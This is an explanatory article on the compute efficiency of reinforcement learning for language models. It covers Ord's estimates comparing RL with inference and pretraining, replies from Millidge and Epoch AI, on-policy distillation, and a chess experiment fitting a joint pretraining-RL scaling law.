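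Ord accepted that his information argument was not quite the right shape to explain the benchmark results, and that he had meant the connection qualitatively. He then used rollout length to link the handicap to the slope. R1-Zero's average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps, or about one token per step. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, the tokens generated up to step T grow as T².
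2. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens, so the number of steps grows as the square root of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute pays for only ten times as many steps.
3. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises with log √C, which is half of log C.

A curve that gains 15 points per tenfold increase in steps would therefore gain 7.5 per tenfold increase in compute. Jacob generalized the result to cases where length grows as the k-th power of the number of steps, in which the slope falls by a factor of k + 1.

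The effect is smaller because R1-Zero's answers did not start at zero length. If they started at 500 tokens and grew by 1.06 tokens per step, the cumulative number of tokens would grow 51-fold between step 800 and step 8,000, or by 1.7 tenfold increases. The slope would fall from 15 points per tenfold increase in steps to 8.8 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

Ord was unsure of all this, writing that it was late and that he had not checked the argument on paper. At first he thought the effect was too small to explain his benchmark estimate. He then suggested that it might explain the whole gap, but only if longer thinking improved results as efficiently as pretraining. That condition contradicts an estimate he had relied on in his post. He also said the argument made "a couple of biggish assumptions".

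The third step of the argument is the weakest. It gives training step 8,000 no extra value for its longer rollouts, but R1-Zero's answers grew because longer reasoning solved more problems. Longer rollouts use more compute per verdict but also raise the score, so counting only the compute overstates the loss. Developers can also avoid the loss by controlling rollout length, as Jacob suggested and Meta later did with Muse Spark, though Jacob thought they would have less reason to do so while good training tasks were scarcer than compute.

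Jacob guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, whereas Ord's estimate implied 3 times as many. He also expected the gap to shrink as RL became expensive, because companies would then have reason to spend more on training data. Both could be right about different periods. On a fixed set of tasks, responses have to stop getting longer at some point, because the model's context is limited and the problems need only so much reasoning. But if companies keep moving to longer tasks, the compute needed for each verdict will keep rising.

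### Whether RL's bits are worth more

R1-Zero's 660 kilobytes of verdicts helped raise its AIME score by 62 points. Counting bits gives no reason to expect such a large gain from so little information. The AI researcher Beren Millidge addressed this puzzle in July 2026, after first agreeing with Ord's reasoning. He observed that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining.

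Millidge speculates that the few bits RL provides are about the goal itself, because the reward depends on whether the model completed the task. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token, and most tokens in most documents have little to do with that task. Ord allows for something similar, writing that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use.

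If pretraining gives 30,000 times as many bits per token as RL, RL supplies more relevant bits per token when fewer than 1 in 30,000 of pretraining's bits help with the task. That is plausible for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics when the pretraining data is general web text. For a million-token agent task, the threshold is 1 in 3 million, which is much harder to meet.

As evidence, Millidge points out that RL beats training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts. Imitation computes a loss on every token, so he argues that it should win easily if the density of information decided the outcome. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those rollouts itself. The only outside information in them is which ones passed, and RL uses the same information. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the method does not subtract an average from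 it, the RL update on fresh rollouts is the same as the imitation update. GRPO differs mainly in also making failed rollouts less probable. The example does show that the number of tokens in a loss is a bad measure of information.

On Millidge's account, RL can teach a task that is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, but it can't teach a language from scratch. Systems that DeepMind and others trained with RL from random parameters needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple Atari games, while language models begin RL already able to read, reason and write code. Developers reduce how much RL has to change through mid-training, which continues pretraining on text that resembles the RL tasks. Mid-training also raises the pass rate, so rollouts give more information.

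He compares RL's quick gains to the effect of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. The updates become less noisy, and loss falls sharply over hundreds or thousands of steps before leveling off again at a value set by the remaining noise. If RL works the same way, larger batches should raise the level at which performance flattens, because they average out more noise. This fits the ScaleRL experiments, where a larger batch gave a higher ceiling, although the extra exploration could also explain that result.

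Ord and Millidge both expect RL's gains to be narrow. Ord proposes that the shortage of information limits a model's breadth. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made the next harder to learn, although DeepMind had hoped it would speed up learning. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, which is why early GPT models had abilities that surprised their makers. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. Patel adds that the gains would be narrow partly because RL can reinforce only what the model tries. A shortcut that often works therefore quickly becomes common, while a more general approach that the model rarely attempts may never get a reward.

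Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 supports the opposite conclusion, since he expects RL to generalize once companies train on enough kinds of task. Counting bits can't settle this disagreement because the count ignores how many kinds of problem the bits come from, and He and colleagues found that the variety of environments mattered more than the number of rollouts.

### Richer rewards

Ord's limit of 1 bit applies to pass/fail rewards, and the simplest way to give the model more feedback is to award partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but over 10,000 tokens that is 0.0032 bits per token, still about 940 times less than pretraining. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score.

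PPO's critic gives feedback throughout a rollout, but it learns from the same rewards as the model, so it adds no new information. It helps RL make better use of the information it already has. A grader trained on human judgments or by a stronger model does add information, but it also rewards the model for outputs it wrongly grades as good.

The densest feedback comes from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades every token of the student's own rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sets each token's advantage to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. In one example, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The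 teacher penalizes the phrases that led to this error but hardly penalizes the wrong final answer, because it follows from them.

Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, which started from a model trained to imitate worked solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

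Distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the compute. In its own experiment, the lab raised a similar student from 60% to 70% with about 150 steps of distillation. It estimates that more imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much compute for the same gain, and that RL would have needed about as much as the extra imitation.

These figures leave out the compute used to produce the teacher. A company that already has a strong model can use distillation to make smaller ones with little compute, but the strongest model has no stronger teacher, so the original discovery still takes compute. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* tries to avoid this by using a model as its own teacher. Such a teacher can outperform the student only if it receives something extra, such as a worked solution or more computation. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used more computation. It searched through many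 possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to predict the moves the search favored. Each position provided far more than one bit of information, and the program needed no outside teacher, but the method requires a search that reliably improves on the model's first guess. Such a search is easier to build for a board game than for software or research.

Dense feedback may also be least reliable on long tasks, which need it most. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a separate article with nearly the same name, summarizes work that found token-by-token grading surprisingly brittle over long tasks and proposed a fix. As a rollout gets longer, the student is more likely to reach situations that its teacher rarely encounters.

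### From bits to capability

The distillation results also test whether capability rises in proportion to information. A teacher that conveys only 0.1 bits per token supplies 1,000 bits over a 10,000-token rollout, compared with 1 bit from a verdict. If capability rose proportionally, distillation should have needed about a thousandth of the rollouts. The Qwen team's saving was tenfold, for a somewhat higher score, and *On Policy Distillation* puts the gains that Thinking Machines Lab reported at 50 to 100 times. Many of the extra bits evidently repeat one another or make little difference to the answer, so a thousandfold difference in bits does not imply an equally large difference in learning.

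The argument is much stronger as a claim about how much compute RL takes. Consider a model with 35 billion active parameters, the same as MAI-Thinking-1, that gets as many rollouts as R1-Zero did. At 20,000 tokens per rollout, RL takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of what Microsoft AI used for pretraining. At a million tokens per rollout, it takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 21%, not counting the extra compute needed to process long contexts. In both cases, the model can learn at most 5.3 million bits from pass/fail rewards. With million-token rollouts, ten times as many would take more than twice as much compute as pretraining.

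Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who worries about training models on month-long projects that each yield one bit of information. Running thousands of projects in parallel would shorten the wait but use just as much compute per bit. Splitting each project into parts that a program can check would reduce the compute per bit, since a million-token rollout with 100 independent checks could give up to 100 bits. This works only if passing the checks leads to a successful project, and for many long projects, nobody has checks that good yet.

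## Estimates comparing reinforcement learning with longer thinking and with pretraining

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared slopes on benchmark charts to estimate how much more RL compute is needed to match the gains from other uses of compute. He concluded that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and about 1,000,000-fold to match the gain from one early GPT model to the next.

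### RL against longer thinking

The slopes for RL and inference come from OpenAI's o1 plots. In the inference plot, a 100-fold increase in compute raises accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. In the RL plot, a 100-fold increase raises it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute and therefore four in RL compute, which is a factor of 10,000.

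The estimate is sensitive to the slope because the slope sets the exponent. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. As a check, Ord uses the o3 chart, which rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases and implies a factor of about 7,400. So 10,000 is a fair round number for AIME, although the check is only partly independent because most of the chart also comes from o1.

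The inference slope has wider support. Ord finds nearly the same climb, from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a mock version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He acknowledges that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or have a different slope, often a worse one. RL compares better where longer thinking helps less. If inference added only 20 points per tenfold increase and RL still added 15, RL would need 1.3 times as many tenfold increases for the same gain, instead of twice as many.

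AIME is a single mathematics contest, so Ord also compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. By his measurement, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The slopes predict a saving of about this size from a tenfold increase in RL compute, because a factor of three is about half of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.

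The comparison of o1 with o3 is much stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-5. OpenAI gave the tenfold figure for training in the first comparison, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Newer models also differ from older ones in ways other than RL. If better pretraining or data produced part of the threefold saving, RL is worth less than Ord's exchange rate implies.

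### From longer thinking to pretraining

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. To express such a step in RL compute, Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the revised version of the essay, relies on two older estimates. One is Andy Jones's 2021 work on programs that play board games, and the other is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. According to Ord, both put 100 times more training compute on a par with roughly 1,000 times more inference. The rest is multiplication:

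1. One GPT-sized step equals three tenfold increases in inference compute.
2. Each tenfold increase in inference equals two tenfold increases in RL compute.
3. One GPT-sized step therefore equals six tenfold increases in RL compute, a factor of 1,000,000.

Ord calls this an educated guess. The table separates what he measured from what he assumed.

| Link in the estimate | Ord's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
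| Gain from inference on AIME | 30 points per tenfold | Read from the o1 chart, with similar slopes on two other tests |
| Gain from RL on AIME | About 15 points per tenfold | Read from the o1 and o3 charts |
| The same exchange rate on other tasks | 10× RL equals 3× inference | Token comparison of o1 and o3, with GPT-5's RL compute inferred |
| Inference needed to match 100× pretraining | 1,000× | Taken from work published before reasoning models |
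| Straight lines over six tenfold increases | | Assumed |

The exchange rate between inference and pretraining, taken from earlier work, is the least reliable number in the calculation. RL changed how much a language model gains from thinking longer, so a rate from 2021 or 2023 may not apply to a model trained to reason. The final figure is also extremely sensitive to this rate and to the RL slope, because both are in the exponent.

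| Assumption | RL tenfolds per inference tenfold | Inference tenfolds per GPT-sized step | RL increase per GPT-sized step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 2 | 3 | 1,000,000× |
| The o1 slopes without rounding | 1.82 | 3 | 280,000× |
| Inference as effective as pretraining | 2 | 2 | 10,000× |
| RL as effective as inference | 1 | 3 | 1,000× |

LessWrong commenter Jacob's lower guess is that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, which means 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute per GPT-sized step. Reasonable estimates therefore span at least a factor of 1,000, and the million-fold estimate is near the pessimistic end.

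Ord's factor of 1,000,000 also depends on extending straight lines far beyond the data, since it is 100 times wider than the widest range on any published chart. Cheng and colleagues call their own extrapolations highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute used in the fit. Ord expects the straight stretch to be the middle of an S-curve, so he is not predicting that accuracy on any one test keeps rising that far. His figure is better read as a claim that RL is a much slower route than pretraining than as a measurement of how much slower.

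### Why the first increases were a bargain

A method with poor returns is still worth using when it takes little compute, and RL initially made up a tiny share of training compute. Suppose pretraining compute stays fixed at 1 unit and RL compute starts at 1% of that.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
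| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same number of points. The first two increases together raise total training compute from 1.01 to 2, while the third raises it to 11. Ord uses the first increase as a rough illustration of the move from o1 to o3. A developer would pay about a tenth more for training and get a gain that would otherwise take three times as many reasoning tokens on every query. That is a very good trade because companies already spend more on running their models than on training them.

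The trade gets worse once RL matches pretraining, which Ord thinks Grok 4 had done by July 2025. He estimates that by October 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about 1,000,000-fold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. By his own exchange rate, that bought the equivalent of one GPT-sized step almost for free. To buy another the same way, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 GPUs in its data center with five data centers of the same size, then run them on five years of the world's electricity production. (Strictly, the total would rise about 500,000-fold, since RL was only half of it. The conclusion is the same.)

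This part of the argument holds even if the exchange rate is far off. In the row of the earlier table most favorable to RL, a GPT-sized step needs only 1,000 times more RL. Starting from equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute, that increase would raise the total from 2 units to 1,001, while getting the same step from 100 times more pretraining would raise it to 101. RL alone would still take about ten times as much compute, assuming that enough good text exists for the larger pretraining run.

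Developers differ in how far they can still scale up RL affordably. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, plots scores on a software-engineering benchmark against the cumulative dollar cost of RL. It reports a cost of $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, on thousands of GPUs. Ten times the larger sum is $26 million, well below the hundreds of millions that Amodei said in January 2025 companies were working toward. So a year after Ord's essay, some developers could still afford at least one more tenfold increase.

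### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Even when RL training is cheap, the resulting model can be expensive to run. Ord argues that RL improves scores mainly by making long reasoning productive, and a company then pays for that reasoning each time someone uses the model. He bases this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was its starting point.

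Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths, using data from Epoch AI. Extending that line back to the length of the older model's shorter answers gives the score Sonnet 3.7 would get with the same number of tokens. He attributes the gap between that score and the older model's actual score to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
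|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. The 92% share for the mock AIME is the least certain, because the older model scored near zero, where a straight line fits poorly. Ord reports that with a sigmoid, the gain at equal length is still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model than he assumes, the part due to RL is smaller still.

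Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 when its thinking mode was off, and counted the improvement between them as the effect of training. But they noted that even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length, which is a good reason to prefer his numbers.

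Ord's percentages depend on which change comes first. He applies RL at the old length and then lengthens the reasoning. Suppose a developer instead began by letting the older model write 30 times as much, and its MATH score rose by only 5 points because it had never learned to use long reasoning. RL would then account for the other 29 of the 34 points. The split is therefore a good measure of how much of the gain comes with a recurring cost, but a poor measure of how much would have happened without RL.

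Sonnet 3.7 also reflects only the first, small amount of RL, and the share of the gain that comes from longer reasoning may change with more RL. If a tenfold increase in inference adds 30 points, o3's threefold saving in tokens over o1 is worth about 14 points at a fixed length. Raising inference tenfold as well, as OpenAI did, would add another 30 points on a test where scores could rise that far. About a third of the combined gain would then come without longer reasoning, compared with 8% on the mock AIME, although that third includes the effect of any other improvements in o3.

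Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, more inference often seems more efficient than more RL. It adds that Ord may even understate the returns to inference, since he mostly leaves out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best. It also agrees that RL makes harder tasks solvable largely by letting models use longer outputs.

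Epoch AI also points out that RL enables some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, including many that METR uses to evaluate agents. These tasks have no exchange rate between RL and inference. An average rate taken from AIME, where the earlier model already solves some problems, leaves them out and so undervalues RL.

### Whether better training methods change the slope

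Epoch AI is more critical of the factor of 10,000. It objects that Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The objection about the axis is partly out of date, because Ord's revised essay of November 2025 reproduces a copy of the o1 chart on which OpenAI marked relative compute. This copy confirms that both plots cover a factor of 100, though it still does not give the absolute amounts.

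The larger objection is that o1 and o3 came from early training methods. Epoch AI cites a smaller study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economize on RL while RL was a small part of its spending. Since then, developers have probably improved their algorithms and built better and more varied tasks. They have also put much of their effort into subjects beyond mathematics and code.

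If the RL slope doubled, a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 would then fall to 100, and his factor of 1,000,000 to 1,000. An improvement that shifted the curve without changing its slope would leave both factors unchanged.

There is little evidence that the slope has doubled at the frontier. Slopes from small runs are a poor guide to larger ones, since ScaleRL's steep curves soon flattened. Epoch AI's point about more varied tasks is stronger than its comparison of recipes, because new tasks can keep performance improving. The article concludes that the 10,000-fold figure deserves "a grain of salt", which seems right, but it gives no alternative estimate.

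### How fast the cost of longer reasoning falls

Ord concludes that RL gains bring a lasting increase in the cost per query. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any level of capability falls very quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

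A threefold fall in eight months comes to 5.2-fold over a year. Epoch AI's own rough estimate of the general trend is 5- to 10-fold per year. It attributes the fall to several causes:

- Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones.
- Better software reduces the computation and memory needed for each token.
- Models learn to reason more concisely, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.
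- Each generation of chips performs more operations per dollar.

At those rates, the cost of a 30-fold increase in reasoning like Sonnet 3.7's would fall back to the original level in about a year and a half to two years. For a 1,000-fold increase, it would take three to four years. In Epoch AI's example, if the fastest rate continued, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

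Epoch AI cautions that models below some size may be too small for general work as agents, however well developers train them. It adds that small models that imitate large ones seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the falling benchmark costs in its own trend may exaggerate the savings on real work.

The two sides also measure different things: Epoch AI tracks the cost of a fixed capability, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the best capability available when it first appears. Both can be right if older capabilities become cheaper while each new generation of models reasons for longer. Users content with last year's performance would then pay less every year, but those who always want the newest might not.

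Falling costs are partly a return to training. GPT-5.2 needed fewer tokens than o4-mini partly because it was a better model. At Ord's exchange rate, RL compute alone would have to grow about 74-fold to save that many tokens. GPT-5.2's higher price per token suggests that it was also larger than o4-mini, so RL probably accounts for only some of the saving. Any saving from RL lowers the cost of every later query, and the accuracy gain on a training curve does not include this return.

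### Ord's later position

Ord has kept his two main estimates but softened his conclusion. In the October essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL, and suggested that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn compute into intelligence effectively. In the November version, he allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, and writes that developers "may be losing" that ability.

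In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a February exchange with readers, he thought developers had roughly one tenfold increase in RL compute left before it matched pretraining compute. They could then make another, since OpenAI had already used ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5. On his exchange rates, the two increases together are worth a tenfold increase in inference, or about 4.6 times more pretraining. He expected at most a modest slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one in 2027 or later.

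In the same thread, Ord said that companies were unlikely to stop scaling RL, and suggested dividing compute in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 among pretraining, RL and inference. His exchange rates lead to the same ratio. If a tenfold increase in RL is worth 1 unit of capability, then a tenfold increase in inference is worth 2 and one in pretraining is worth 3. For P units of pretraining, R of RL and I of inference, capability rises as

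3 log P + log R + 2 log I.

A fixed amount of compute is best divided so that a little more would add the same amount in each use. This means 3/P = 1/R = 2/I, where P, R and I are the compute used for pretraining, RL and inference. RL gets a sixth of the total, a third as much as pretraining. That share stays the same as the total grows, so slow returns alone do not make RL a waste. By this rule, a company that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining is using too much for RL.

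The formula treats the three gains as independent, but Ord's own study of Sonnet 3.7 is evidence that they are not. If RL is what makes long reasoning useful, some of the gain that the formula assigns to inference belongs to RL, and RL's best share is larger than a sixth. Ord also expects pretraining's share to decline as high-quality text runs out.

### Thinking for longer than in training

By late 2026 the returns to longer thinking had changed too. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when they use more compute on a task than they did in training. He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 did not. If such a model had reasoned for at most 100,000 tokens during RL, using a million tokens on a task later would not help it. Some newer models do keep improving, which he calls compute extrapolation. He believes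 AI companies began to master it only within the previous twelve months, and perhaps only in some subjects.

Tillman describes the effect with two numbers, a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of training-time compute at which performance stops rising. The slope is the ratio of gains beyond the training range to the gains the earlier trend would have produced. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gained 30 points per tenfold increase in compute within the range would gain 15 points per tenfold increase beyond it, about the same as Ord's figure for RL. Tillman measures from the point below which 99% of training compute falls, so that one unusually long training task does not distort the result.

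Whether models can extrapolate to longer reasoning than they were trained on affects the cost of RL because the longest rollouts are the most expensive. If its models extrapolate, a developer can train on shorter tasks and still sell longer reasoning; otherwise, it has to pay for long rollouts in training before customers can benefit from long reasoning. The factor of 10,000 comes from o1-era models, when the amount of useful reasoning still depended on what RL had covered.

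The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, may also limit the returns to longer thinking. In a later forum comment, Ord noted that the usual curves for reasoning length stop before a model fills this window, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, the model has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary. Ord guesses that the curves become slightly less steep there, and that running many copies of a model in parallel may then become competitive with letting one copy think for longer.

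## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Ord's exchange rates between RL and pretraining rely on charts that different teams made from different models. A more direct approach is to pretrain versions of one model for many different lengths of time, run RL on each, and see which combination scores best for its total compute. This would cost far too much with large language models, so Shen and colleagues did it in 2026 with small models that play chess.

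### The chess experiment

Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The models use the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models but have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They write each move in four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination, and a flag for special cases such as check. After pretraining, the models learned by imitation to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one. The researchers then used RL to train them on puzzles that have a single correct line of play, with a reward of 1 for a rollout if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

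RL started from 36 checkpoints, which are models saved after different amounts of pretraining, in four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters). Each run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Chess experiments like these need relatively little compute, and 2,000 steps with the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. Chess also gave the researchers unusual control over the data, because they could remove every pretraining game that reached a position used in the puzzles. Nobody can filter web text as thoroughly.

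The test set has 1,480 puzzles in five levels of difficulty. Shen and colleagues fitted their main equation to pass@1 on the third and fourth levels, because the larger models nearly mastered the easy puzzles and the models rarely solved the hardest ones.

### The joint law

The equation predicts the score after RL from both stages of training:

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

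R is pass@1 after RL, and C_RL is the RL compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens. L_pt is the pretraining loss, measured on human games the model has not seen. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of the range they consider. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the reference compute scores f − g.

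Lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after RL, and the prediction improves the longer RL runs. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score is 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that ranking the checkpoints by loss also ranks them perfectly by score. Longer RL therefore does not erase the differences between checkpoints or make up for weak pretraining.

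More pretraining data also makes RL's slope steeper. The slope has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of T. When the researchers refitted the equation, leaving out one model size at a time, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Combining the fitted formulas shows how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. The table below starts from a loss of 0.61 and assumes the best division of pretraining compute between model size and data.

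| Pretraining compute | Loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain from RL, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.61 | 3.4% | 8.1% | 4.7 |
| 10× | 0.52 | 8.2% | 18.6% | 10.4 |
| 100× | 0.47 | 13.3% | 32.3% | 19.0 |
| 1,000× | 0.45 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 27.2 |
| 10,000× | 0.43 | 20.4% | 53.8% | 33.4 |

The same RL compute adds about 5 points to the weakest checkpoint and 27 to one with a thousand times more pretraining. These figures are rough because loss predicts scores less well before RL than after it, and because at least one end of the table lies outside the thousandfold range that the pretraining runs covered.

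Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the rest. The typical error was 1.9 points when they used only the model's size and number of tokens, and 1.0 point when they used its measured loss. Leaving out all runs of the largest model raised the error to 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes, so extending the law to much bigger models is risky. The law is better at ranking checkpoints than at predicting how scores change within a single run. When it used only size and tokens, its predictions for the median run were less accurate than a flat line at that run's average score. The researchers explain that scores in many runs barely rose, which left little change to predict.

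The runs of the 20-million-parameter model lasted long enough to fit a sigmoid like ScaleRL's. Across ten runs, the ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. These runs all used the same RL recipe, so the ceiling measured on one checkpoint depends partly on its pretraining.

### The best share of compute for RL

For a fixed total budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. Among the 20-million-parameter runs, RL's share of compute in the best combinations rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. Shen and colleagues then used the law to score hundreds of hypothetical splits at each budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model starts to perform best to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does.

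RL's share grows in this calculation because pretraining reaches diminishing returns first. In the table above, the third tenfold increase in pretraining adds 12 points to the final score and the fourth adds 9. The law assumes that each tenfold increase in RL adds the same number of points, or slightly more as pretraining data grows. If RL started to level off within the budgets considered, its best share would stop rising. The law has no ceiling, so it cannot be used to predict when that would happen. The exact split matters little because a fairly wide range of shares comes within half a point of the best score, although that range shifts toward more RL as the budget grows.

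Under the rule behind Ord's 3:1:2 split, compute is best divided between RL and pretraining in proportion to how much a tenfold increase in each improves performance. If the best share for RL is 20%, a tenfold increase in RL therefore improves performance about a quarter as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. If the best share is 28%, it improves performance about two fifths as much. Ord's estimate of a third lies between the two. This agreement deserves little weight, because chess puzzles and AIME are very different and Ord's figure depends on many assumptions.

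These shares apply to pass@1. On pass@16, RL helped the smallest model, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. More pretraining was often the better use of compute there. A developer whose customers will make many attempts at each problem and check the results should therefore put a smaller share of compute into RL than one whose customers need the first answer to be right.

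Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, find a different trend in a mathematical model of training. In their model, pretraining learns which features of the data are informative, and a one-layer network then uses those features to make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Imitation training corrects every decision, though some of the corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision in the series is right. With six decisions, a network that gets each decision right half the time receives a reward in 1.6% of attempts, and one that gets each right 90% of the time receives it in 53%.

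When Patel and colleagues divided compute among pretraining, imitation training and RL, pretraining received the largest share, while RL's share first rose with the budget and then fell. Longer imitation training gets RL past the early period when rewards are rare and raises the level that RL eventually reaches, so at large budgets imitation training became the better use of extra compute. Shen and colleagues fixed the amount of imitation training, so extra compute could go only to pretraining or RL, which may partly explain why RL's share rose in their results. However, the mathematical model has its own bias, because it keeps pretrained features frozen during RL and therefore assumes that pretraining limits the final result.

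### Which buys more per unit of compute

Whether additional compute helps more in pretraining or in RL depends on how much of each a model has already had. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 12 points and a tenfold increase in RL adds 4, roughly the ratio that the chess results imply. The table shows the gain from one more unit of compute.

| Pretraining so far | RL so far | Gain from 1 more unit of pretraining | Gain from 1 more unit of RL |
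|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1 unit | 0.05 points | 1.20 points |
| 100 units | 33 units | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 100 units | 100 units | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |

In the first row, adding a given amount of compute to RL yields more than 20 times as much improvement as adding it to pretraining. In the last row, it yields less, although neither slope has changed. The first row represents the start of Ord's illustration, when RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, and the last row represents the point where the two are equal. Evidence of excellent returns early on can therefore be consistent with evidence of poor returns later.

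Pretraining and RL are also complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. Better pretraining gives RL a higher starting success rate, and more pretraining data makes performance improve faster with additional RL. RL gave limited gains when it started from weakly pretrained chess models. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies RL to unfinished language-model checkpoints to examine how early RL can usefully begin.

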